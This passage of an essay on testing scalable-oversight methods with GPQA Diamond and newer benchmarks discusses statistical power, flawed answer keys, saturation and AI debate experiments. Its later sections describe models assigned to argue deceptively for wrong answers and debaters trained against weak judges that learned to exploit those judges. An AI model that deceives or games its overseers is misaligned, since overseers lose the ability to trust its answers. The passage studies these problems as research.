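Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if one person's result on a question gives no information about another's, and 1 if everyone succeeds or fails together. With *m* judgements per question, the variance grows by the design effect,

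1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ, the correlation between judgements of the same question, is 0.2, five judgements per question give a design effect of 1.8, and the 170 judgements are worth only about 94 independent ones. Each additional historian adds less information, and however many take part, 34 questions can't be worth more than 34/0.2 = 170 independent judgements.

The same problem arises when one person answers many questions. After exclusions, the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had four participants per task, each of whom answered 100 questions with the model. Even if ρ between one person's answers were only 0.05, the design effect would be 5.95, and the 400 answers per task would estimate how well people in general do about as precisely as 67 independent answers.

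In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how large the effect can be for models. Some of the test problems were school mathematics questions generated from templates, with different names and numbers in each version. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it varied by 9.2 points, and a 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the target score only 51% of the time. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike than questions from the same template, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

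Questions written by the same expert can also form hidden groups. A chemist who writes ten questions on her speciality may use the same idea in several of them, or repeat a misconception in their answer keys. Organisers should record who wrote each question so that others can check for this.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval based on the observed similarity within groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Many evaluators seem to ignore such problems. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

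Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even clustered standard errors are too small when there are only a few groups. Only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals. Qiu suggests estimating ρ before the study from earlier data. In the mathematics test, a pilot of 15 original questions and their variants predicted the loss of precision closely when the calculation allowed for the limited number of templates. The simpler design-effect formula underestimated the loss by 13% to 21%. For a search-resistant set, the earlier data could come from the validation records. Three non-expert attempts at each of several hundred questions would give a reasonable estimate of ρ for people working without the model.

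### The same questions in both conditions

Having both groups of historians judge the same questions, which is called pairing, can also make a comparison more precise. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears when researchers subtract one score from the other.

In the example with 34 questions and ρ = 0.2, if each group gets different questions, the 170 judgements per group are worth 94 independent ones. If the groups share the questions, and the method helps equally on all of them, the 170 judgements are worth about 210 (170/0.8), more than twice as many, with no extra questions needed.

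That is the best case, because a method may help much more on recall-bound questions than on reasoning-bound ones, and pairing doesn't remove this variation. It would take more questions to tell whether the average gain on these 34 is typical.

Researchers can also pair participants. One historian judges the odd-numbered questions with debate and the even-numbered ones without, and another does the reverse. Nobody sees a question twice, and differences in ability largely cancel out too. However, a historian who has watched several debates may judge better without one, so the order needs to vary between participants.

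For two models, Miller writes the variance of the difference as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the last term is larger when the models find the same questions hard. His worked example contains a slip. With a correlation of 0.5, he reduces the question part of the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula reduces it by half, to 1/12. He calculates that two models answering 198 questions once each must differ by 13.2 points for a comparison to have 80% power, or by 7.5 points with ten answers per question. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8. Either way, Diamond is a blunt instrument for comparing similar models.

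### Baselines from the people who chose the questions

If a question set's human baseline comes from the same people whose answers were used to select the questions, it can be off by more than any of these error bars.

The effect is easiest to see when three people guess at random among four options and the organisers keep each question that at most one of them gets right. The chance that none is right is 27/64, the same as the chance that exactly one is right. On average, then, half the kept questions have no correct answers and half have one out of three, so the guessers' recorded score is 17%. Three new guessers would average 25% on the same questions. A reader who saw only the 17% might wrongly conclude that the distractors were misleading.

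Selecting questions raises the experts' recorded score. Suppose expert validators are right 65% of the time, and organisers keep only the questions that both validators get right. The recorded score on those questions is 100%, however well new experts would do. If every question is equally hard, new experts will score 65%. If instead all experts know the same 53% of the answers and guess the rest among four options, the filter removes nearly all the guessed questions, and new experts will score 96%. We can't tell from the validators' own answers on the finished set which of these cases is closer to the truth.

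Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the accuracy of Diamond's expert validators as 81.2%. It is below 100% because Diamond includes some questions that one expert got wrong through a clear mistake. If the 81.2% counts both experts' original answers, only one expert independently matched the answer key on about 38% of Diamond, or some 74 questions.

In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions. They had no part in choosing the questions, and they did worse than the experts who had. They scored just under 70%, according to a press article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The 70% expert baseline that OpenAI now gives for GPQA probably comes from this result.

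Selection may explain much, but not necessarily all, of the 11-point gap. OpenAI's experts may also have had less time, smaller bonuses or a poorer match between their specialities and the questions. The announcement of o1 doesn't report these details or how many experts took part. Their score is still the better estimate of how a new specialist would do on Diamond, but researchers running a sandwiching study would do better to recruit their own specialists, under conditions they can report.

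The date when models overtook the experts also depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI says o1 did so in September 2024, when it scored about 78%. The AI Index credits OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% later that year, because o1 was below the index's expert baseline of 81.2%. The claim for o1 is uncertain, since it led OpenAI's experts by only 8 points. If those experts gave one answer per question, the margin of error on that lead was almost 9 points, though a paired analysis might have narrowed that margin.

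### More questions or better-checked ones?

Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on the 969 he calculates for detecting a 3-point difference between models. With the slip corrected, that figure is about 730. At GPQA's approximate cost of $200 per question, 1,000 questions would cost about $200,000. Expert annotation can cost far more. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

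Suppose a project has $60,000 to test whether debate raises historians' accuracy from 50% to 65%. It can buy 300 questions at $200 each or 200 questions at $300 each. The extra $100 pays for another hour of expert checking, enough for two more blind validations and half an hour of discussion. Suppose this reduces the share of questions with wrong answer keys from 15% to 5%, which is optimistic but not absurd. Each question gets one judgement with debate and one without, and for simplicity the calculation treats the two judgements as independent.

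How much a wrong answer key affects the score depends on the question. If neither answer in the debate is true, debate may leave the score at 50%. If one is true but the key names the other, recorded accuracy falls from 50% to 35% as judges get better at picking the true answer.

| | 300 questions, 15% wrong keys | 200 questions, 5% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain if wrong keys hide the benefit | 12.8 points | 14.3 points |
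| Power | 89% | 83% |
| Measured gain if wrong keys reverse the benefit | 10.5 points | 13.5 points |
| Power | 74% | 79% |

The two plans are about equally good at detecting whether debate helps at all, and which is better depends on how the wrong answer keys affect the results. The smaller set gives a better estimate of how much debate helps, closer to the true 15 points in both cases. Adding questions of the same quality to the larger set would narrow its error bar without correcting the error in its estimate.

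The project can also recover some of the precision lost with a smaller set by asking several historians to judge each question and using the same questions in both conditions. Extra historians can't correct a wrong answer key, however. For oversight studies that hope to find gains of 10 or 15 points, a couple of hundred well-checked questions are therefore usually a better use of money than a larger set with more errors. A company that wants to rank models a point or two apart needs many more questions, but wrong keys do less damage to a ranking if they affect all the models about equally.

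## What can the sets still be used for once models outperform their validators?

GPQA Diamond can no longer rank the best models, because too many of them answer nearly every question correctly. Vals AI tested more than 130 models on it, including these:

| Model | Score on Diamond |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50% |
| o1 | 73% |
| o3 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 92% |
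| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 95% |

By September 2026, no later model on the list had beaten the last of these, and 26 models scored above 90%. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both scored 93.43%, although Fable costs about 13 times as much per token. Vals AI has archived the set and no longer runs new models on it. Artificial Analysis still does, and its highest score is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. The best models now score so near the ceiling that the set no longer separates them, which is called saturation. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, called GPQA "clearly saturated" in the organization's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

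The 65% expert score often shown beside these results is for the full GPQA set. In 2024, o1 outscored the experts OpenAI had recruited to answer the Diamond subset.

Models still have some room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the record had reached 48.4% by February 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, at 61.4%. Live Science also reports that human experts score about 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with the audits in which specialists disputed 15% to 18% of the answers.

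In an Epoch AI podcast, Burnham argues that a high GPQA score shows, as intended, that the model can solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems of the same kind, so he doesn't regard saturation as a failure. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is more cautious about such scores. In 2020, he would have expected models that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than they did. But even Burnham's narrower claim is a problem for sandwiching, because the historian and the chemist have to judge problems of that same kind.

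### Scores above the ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the highest score a model can reach by answering valid questions correctly, without matching flawed answer keys. In his NYU post, Rein uses expert agreement to estimate a ceiling of 74% for GPQA's full collection. He assumes that models learn to answer the valid questions first, so gains above the ceiling have to come from the flawed ones. A model can make those gains by predicting question writers' mistakes.

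An example question in Vals AI's published prompts shows how this can work. A chemist dissolves 0.056 grams of iron (1 millimole) in 10 ml of hydrobromic acid, which contains 1 millimole of bromide, and then adds a permanganate solution with 0.02 millimoles per ml. The permanganate reacts first with the iron and then with the bromide. The solver has to give the total volume of solution added when each reaction is complete. The keyed answer is 25 ml and 35 ml.

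That answer seems to be wrong. One unit of permanganate reacts with five units of iron or five of bromide, so each reaction needs 0.2 millimoles of permanganate, or 10 ml. The two points should be at 10 ml and 20 ml, which is not among the options. A solver who gets this result can still pick the keyed answer, because it is the only option with two points 10 ml apart. But a solver less willing to overlook the error might choose "one point, 10ml" and be marked wrong.

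Rein considers the ability to predict such mistakes interesting in itself, and a physicist or chemist who reviews other people's work would probably agree. But a chemistry score isn't supposed to measure that ability.

His method of locating the ceiling is less convincing for very hard questions. Experts also disagree with a key when they make mistakes of their own, so a model can exceed the level of expert agreement by making fewer mistakes. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged about 22%, the method would put the ceiling below the score that novices using models have already reached. It is implausible that those novices passed it by learning to predict the virologists' errors.

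The ceiling also rises a little if models can guess. Suppose a share *f* of the questions is valid, and a model answers all of those correctly and guesses the rest among four options. Its expected score is

ceiling = f + (1 − f)/4.

For a score of 96.3%, this gives *f* = (0.963 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 95%. If Astra got some valid questions wrong, *f* has to be higher. It can be lower only if Astra matched flawed keys more often than guessing would allow. Astra missed about seven of Diamond's 198 questions, so the number of flawed keys it must have matched is easy to work out:

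| Share of valid questions | Flawed questions | Ceiling with guessing | Flawed keys Astra must have matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 51 | 81% | at least 44 (86%) |
| 85% | 30 | 89% | at least 22 (75%) |
| 90% | 20 | 93% | at least 12 (63%) |
| 95% | 10 | 96% | at least 3 (26%) |

Rein put the valid share of Diamond between 74% and 100%. The bottom of that range now looks very unlikely, unless models have memorised the answers. A model might work out what the writer of the iron question had in mind, but it would have to do something similar for 44 of 51 questions. The statistical audit that flagged 3.6% of the Diamond questions it analysed is also consistent with a valid share of 95% or more.

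Memorisation is harder to rule out, because copies of the questions have been online for years. Researchers could change the quantities in each question, have specialists recalculate the answers and test the models again. A model that has memorised the original answers should do noticeably worse on the new versions. Researchers could also remove the answer options. If a model answers "10 and 20" without the options and "25 and 35" with them, it can do the chemistry and is adjusting its answer to fit the mistake.

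### What the experiment loses

In the original sandwiching setup, the chemist supplied both the upper reference point and the correct answers. Once a model outperforms her, her performance is no longer the upper reference point, and her answers become less reliable for grading the model.

If the historian simply copies a model that scores 96.3%, she also scores 96.3%, well above the experts whom OpenAI recruited. An oversight method can then add at most 3.7 points, and it can easily do harm. Suppose she corrects a share *c* of the model's mistakes and wrongly overturns a share *r* of its correct answers. She beats copying only if

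0.037c > 0.963r.

Even if she corrects every mistake, she lowers overall accuracy if she overturns more than 3.8% of the correct answers. If she corrects half the mistakes, the limit is 1.9%. Even if she corrected half and overturned no correct answers, a study would need about 1,200 independent judgements per group to detect the gain, and all of it would come from three or four questions.

Those few questions are also the least reliable in the set, because wrong keys make up a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves, as on HLE. If four of Diamond's keys are wrong and Astra answers all four of those questions correctly, they account for more than half of the roughly seven questions on which Astra disagrees with the key.

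### Settling a disputed question

Suppose a model insists on 10 ml and 20 ml for the iron question. The researchers can't settle this by asking which side has the better record, since the model now has a better record than most chemists. They need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either side:

1. Two chemists who have seen neither answer solve the question without its options. If both get 10 and 20, the key is in trouble.
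2. The researchers find the first step at which the two answers part. Here it is the volume needed for the iron, which anyone with a periodic table and the reaction equation can calculate.
3. The chemists read both arguments without knowing which came from the model, and say where one of them fails.
4. The question's writer replies, and the chemists give a verdict with reasons.

The writer's reply could matter a good deal here, because the arithmetic may have been right and the mass wrong. With 0.14 grams of iron instead of 0.056, the first point falls at 25 ml and the second at 35 ml, as in the key. A chemist would also object that dissolving 1 millimole of iron takes 2 millimoles of acid and there is only 1 in the question, so about half of the iron would stay solid. Adding more hydrobromic acid would add bromide too, which would move the second point.

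Besides ruling for the model or the key, the researchers should therefore be able to rule that no option is correct or that nobody can settle the question as written. They would have to rewrite the iron question or drop it. They should also check some questions on which the model and the key agree, to avoid the bias that threatened HLE's corrections.

This is affordable for Diamond. At GPQA's rates, two blind attempts at a question cost about $50, so Diamond's seven disputes would cost about $350. Opus 5.5 disagrees with the key on about 965 of HLE's 2,500 questions, and two blind attempts at each would cost more than $48,000, not counting any discussion.

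Expertise is a limit as well as money. The iron dispute depends on a short calculation, and a chemist who sees it laid out will recognise the error. Other disputes depend on a long argument that no available specialist could have produced. A chemist who reads such an argument is in the same position as the historian, and her verdict shows what convinced her rather than what is true. Where possible, the researchers should look for a calculation, an experiment or a formal proof that doesn't depend on her opinion.

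### Working with the old questions

A set that is too easy for the latest models is still hard for historians without access to AI, so researchers can pair historians with weaker models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both score about 50% on Diamond, so a historian who always accepted their answers would be wrong about half the time. Llama has the advantage that researchers can download its weights and keep a copy after newer models replace it.

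The obvious objection is that the historian may learn to spot mistakes, such as contradictions and careless arithmetic, that a weak model makes and a stronger one would avoid. Researchers can check for this by running the same method with several models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku (38% on Diamond), GPT-4o (50%) and o1 (73%). If the historian catches 60% of the first model's errors, 45% of the second's and 30% of the third's, the method probably won't work well with a current model. The comparison is fair only on questions that all three models got wrong, since the stronger models' mistakes will mostly be on harder questions.

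Researchers can also have a strong model argue for an assigned answer, which is correct on half the questions and a distractor on the other half. The historian has to decide whether to accept the model's argument. A historian who always accepts it will again score 50%, however good the model is at chemistry. This tests the overseer against the fluency and knowledge of current systems, which an old model lacks. It is probably the most useful way to reuse Diamond, but it works only if the answer keys are secure.

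A model told to argue for a wrong answer may also write differently from one that reached that answer by mistake. It might hedge, or leave a gap that a careful reader would notice. Testing the historian with both assigned wrong answers from a strong model and natural mistakes from a weaker one would show whether the historian handles them equally well.

Either design works better with questions that specialists have checked again. Having two new specialists answer each Diamond question blind would cost about $9,900 at GPQA's rates. Researchers could then keep only the questions on which both specialists' answers match the key. They would lose some sound questions, but 150 good ones are enough for a sandwiching study.

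Re-verifying a question set can make it better for testing overseers, but it doesn't keep the questions difficult for models. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, the first four tiers of which have known answers. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models much the same. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version of the hardest tier. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier earlier in 2026.

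Finally, an organisation can use the questions to check its overseers instead of its models. It could mix 60 wrong answers to questions with secure keys into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many she accepts. If she accepts 15, her error rate on such questions is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 37%. That is precise enough to show that she needs help, but not to compare her with a colleague who accepts 12. The same check works poorly for AI overseers, because a recent model may already know the answers and so would not need to judge the argument.

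All of these uses require preventing human participants from using current chatbots, since even GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models on Vals AI's list, scores 92% on Diamond.

### What makes a set last?

Organisers who want a new set have reason to ask which design choices delay saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for an answer in 60 text-only benchmarks. They take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and divide the gap by its estimated standard error:

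R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

One saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models have nearly equal scores. Its standard error uses the square root of the number of questions as the effective sample size, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which counts as high. Even among those less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own. But when the researchers considered all the factors together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, which was higher in older benchmarks and lower in larger ones.

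Two popular precautions, keeping questions private and using open-ended formats instead of multiple choice, made no visible difference to how saturated benchmarks were. Sets curated by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age. GPQA fits this pattern, since Burnham dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release.

The finding about private questions is weak because only eight of the benchmarks were private. It is also about how long a set can rank models, not whether a non-expert with web access can find the answers.

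The result on size needs more caution, because part of the link between size and saturation follows from how the index is defined. A larger set has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models gives a larger R and a lower index. With Vals AI's top five scores, Diamond has an index of 0.97 by the study's formula, but only 0.64 if all 198 questions count in full. Akhtar and colleagues found that changing the settings left the ranking of benchmarks similar but moved most of them to a different category.

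The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. If four models score 0% on a set of 68 problems and the best solves two, the index is about 0.78, so a test on which nearly every model scored zero counts as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this and call such a case stagnation, because the models' scores are similar but not near the maximum. The scores in this example are the first results on one of the sets meant to replace the old kind.

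### Giving up part of the recipe

Burnham describes the classic reasoning benchmark as having four features: the tasks are text-only, they take a human expert hours at most, the answers are easy to grade, and experts do better than models. He thinks this combination no longer works and that organisers should give up at least one feature. His advice is about measuring models, so a sandwiching researcher has to consider how giving up each feature would affect the experiment.

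Dropping the text-only format would sacrifice the least. Burnham's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. But the historian could do it too, so it doesn't test oversight. The images would have to be ones that take a specialist to interpret, such as a photograph of a failed experiment, and organisers would have to repeat the expert and non-expert tests from the beginning.

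Longer tasks keep the experts ahead for a while, but each expert attempt then costs days of pay. These tasks may not stay hard for long. Adamczewski's MirrorCode asks an AI system to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. In the podcast, he says that models had already rebuilt a program whose original has about 16,000 lines. He guesses that rebuilding it would take an unassisted engineer several weeks.

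If organisers give up easy grading, they can use work that people already judge, such as journal submissions. Burnham's example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. This is closer to what overseers do, and experts still give the verdict. Their judging is expensive, though, and its quality depends on who the judges are.

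The last option is to stop relying on experts to know more than the models, and to use problems that nobody has solved. This is the most direct response to models that outperform their validators, and Epoch AI has built two sets of such problems.

### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

FrontierMath: Open Problems contains 50 problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Each comes with a verifier, a program that can check proposed solutions. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding one is extremely hard, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. A researcher from Anthropic reported a solution in August 2026 and credited three people and Claude, according to the change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page.

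Few questions in mathematics have answers of this kind. Most ask for a proof of a general statement, and a program can't check an ordinary written proof. A verifier also can't confirm that the object doesn't exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the verifiers could accept. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

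It can also be unclear what a solved problem shows about the model. Epoch at first credited solutions either to AI or to people, but in September it added a third label for joint work. One mathematician who had worked with AI on a problem about symmetry groups said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions.

The second set avoids some of these difficulties by requiring formal proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. It must write its answer in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting.

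In the first run, each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge task. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it needed a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

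The set is also shrinking quickly. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends, so that memorised proofs don't count, but this will leave fewer problems for each new model.

Both sets are a real advance on Diamond for measuring what models can do beyond human experts. They are awkward for sandwiching, though, because a solution that a program can check doesn't need an overseer. The historian could run the verifier on the Hadamard matrix herself and be as certain of the result as any mathematician.

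Researchers could still use the Lean checker if they withheld it from the historian, who would read the 18-page proof without the Lean version and decide whether to accept it. The checker would show whether the proof was correct. This would cover one of the chemist's two jobs, even for proofs that no expert could have found. Mathematicians in the relevant field could judge the same proofs to provide the upper reference point.

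Raw attempts would make poor material for this, since a historian who rejected all of Astra's first 68 would have been right about 66 of them. The researchers would need roughly equal numbers of sound and unsound proofs. They could make the unsound ones by planting an error in a verified proof, much as *Tampered ML* did with experiment designs. A mathematician would also have to read the written proof and the Lean version to confirm that they match.

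First Proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, still relies on experts. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but never published, so a search can't find the solutions and at least one expert is known to have solved each one. In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This gives researchers studying sandwiching correct and incorrect proofs, expert verdicts and private answers, a combination that no saturated set can offer. But ten problems are very few, the referees' judgements are partly subjective, and the organisers have to recruit referees again for every new system they test.

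## Is this the kind of difficulty that oversight has to handle?

Researchers who test oversight methods on GPQA assume that the trouble a historian has checking a chemistry answer resembles the trouble people will have checking the answers of AI systems that know more than any expert.

The best argument for studying oversight with these questions is that the overseer really lacks the knowledge to answer them. In many earlier experiments, researchers created her disadvantage themselves, by hiding a text from her or limiting her reading time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call such limits artificial. They expect future AI systems to differ from people in reasoning and factual knowledge as well, and want experiments to use gaps of that kind. GPQA has such a gap, since its non-expert validators scored only 34% even with web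 access. A degree in the subject would close it, but an overseer can't earn one in the time she has to judge an answer. Because the correct answers are known, researchers can also score her verdicts, which they can't do for the problems that oversight is ultimately meant for.

There are four main arguments against the bet.

### Short questions with settled answers

An overseer may have to judge a research plan or a month of software work, which may be good in some respects and bad in others, without being told which claim to check. She rarely has just four options to choose between, as she would in an exam question that identifies the one thing in dispute.

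But long pieces of work depend on short technical claims. If a method can't help the historian decide whether a reaction gives a particular product, it is unlikely to help her with a report that contains fifty such claims. Failure on GPQA is therefore more informative than success, since a method that succeeds there may still fail when the overseer must first find the weak point.

The second argument is that validation removes the questions experts dispute, while real overseers have to deal with disputed and badly worded questions, which a dishonest adviser can exploit. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which a model acting as judge had chosen the wrong answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. In six of the debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by interpreting it in a way that suited its side. Removing ambiguous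 questions gives dishonest debaters fewer such chances, so a validated set probably makes debate look safer than it is.

Researchers can't simply put the disputed questions back, because they would have no answer to score against. But they could add some questions that specialists agree are ambiguous, and let the historian answer that a question can't be settled as written, which would be the correct answer for those questions. This would cover ambiguity but not disagreement between experts about the facts, which no answer key can represent.

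### Two groups of people

In these question sets, a chemist can answer the chemistry questions that stump a historian. But oversight researchers worry about systems that may produce answers no chemist can check, and a method that brings a historian up to a chemist's level might not help a chemist check those answers at all.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how a task can be beyond any single expert because it needs several specialities at once. GPQA leaves out most such questions because one specialist has to write each question and two others have to be able to answer it.

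Their proposal uses what specialists can still do. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may be sure that it isn't a heart disease. Researchers pick one of *K* possible answers at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. Among the questions on which the specialist says no, let *q* be the share in which the model also avoided the rejected answer. The model's accuracy is then estimated as

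A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and *q* = 0.9, that gives an estimated accuracy of 70%, although nobody has recorded a correct answer. At that accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many questions as an ordinary answer key to give an equally precise estimate. It also needs options from different specialities. The four options in a chemistry question may all be products of the same reaction, and then one chemist has to judge them all.

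Sets of unsolved problems are also beyond every expert, but a computer checks the answers, so an overseer has little to do. It is more practical to vary the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system and measure what happens as it widens. Recchia and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges became less accurate as the single model advising them became stronger, because they agreed with it more. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate. Such a trend is better evidence about future systems than one score from one pair of overseer and system, but it is still an extrapolation and may not hold. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games and found that every method succeeded less often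 as the overseen system became stronger.

### A model with nothing to gain

A model that gets a chemistry question wrong has usually just made a mistake, but oversight also has to work when a model can answer correctly and deliberately misleads the non-expert checking its answer, such as a historian.

Researchers usually imitate a deceptive model by telling a model to argue for a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects that defending a false statement is only lying if the debater believes it to be false. A weak model that doesn't know the right answer may sincerely believe the one it was told to defend. Current models know nearly all the answers on GPQA, so most of the wrong answers they are assigned go against their beliefs. But if models argue less persuasively against their beliefs, as that paper's title suggests,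 the non-expert faces an easier opponent than a model that had learned to deceive. Kenton and colleagues add that developers train chat models to be honest, which may make them poor at arguing for falsehoods.

People's methods for catching mistakes may not work on deliberate deception either. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants chose the right answer in 72 conversations where the model had originally given the wrong one. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. A model that lied consistently would give participants much less evidence to use.

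This is a weakness of the experiments more than of the questions. Researchers can supply the incentive by using the same questions to train debaters that are rewarded for convincing the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from the same year that trained models through debate. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, by Kenton and others, debate training led to less gaming of the reward than standard training on AI feedback.

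### Weaker models judge debates about GPQA

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used GPQA as one of nine tasks in an experiment, with 128 questions from each. They reduced each multiple-choice question to the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro each argued for one of the answers over three rounds, and a language model acting as judge then chose between the answers. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

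The researchers compared debate with two baselines. In direct answering, the judge chose an answer alone. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

GPQA appeared in two versions. In the "closed" version, neither the debaters nor the judge had any extra material. In the "extractive" version, only the debaters saw an expert's explanation of the correct answer. They could quote from it, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The table compares debate with direct answering, where the judge also had no text. Each column pools GPQA with other question sets of the same type.

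| Judge | Debaters have a text that the judge lacks | Nobody has a text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The clear gains from debate depend on the hidden text. Even there, every judge did best when it read the text itself, so debate conveyed only part of the missing information. Khan and colleagues similarly found on QuALITY that verified quotations helped judges more when the debaters' arguments were left out. If a historian lacked only a document, she could be given it. Her real problem is closer to the closed version, where Kenton and colleagues describe the benefit of debate as small or absent.

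Even that result is only partly about GPQA, which supplied one fifth of the closed questions. A score on its 128 questions alone would have a margin of error of about eight points, so a small benefit could go undetected.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, which may be worse than answering alone. A consultant defending a wrong answer can also obscure the relevant evidence, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says caused many of the human judges' errors in an earlier experiment. Yet *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes comparison with consultancy as the usual method in this literature. An improvement over the judge answering alone is much stronger evidence that debate helps.

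Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. The historian could also fail to recognise a good objection.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They chose programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, because most of the other benchmarks they surveyed were saturated or had unreliable answer keys. One model proposed an answer, a second copy of it could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In their version of consultancy, the first model defended its own answer without a critic, so no model was assigned a false answer to defend.

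The judge's success is measured with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything gets a low score. The middle columns show how many problems each model solved alone.

| Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
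| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

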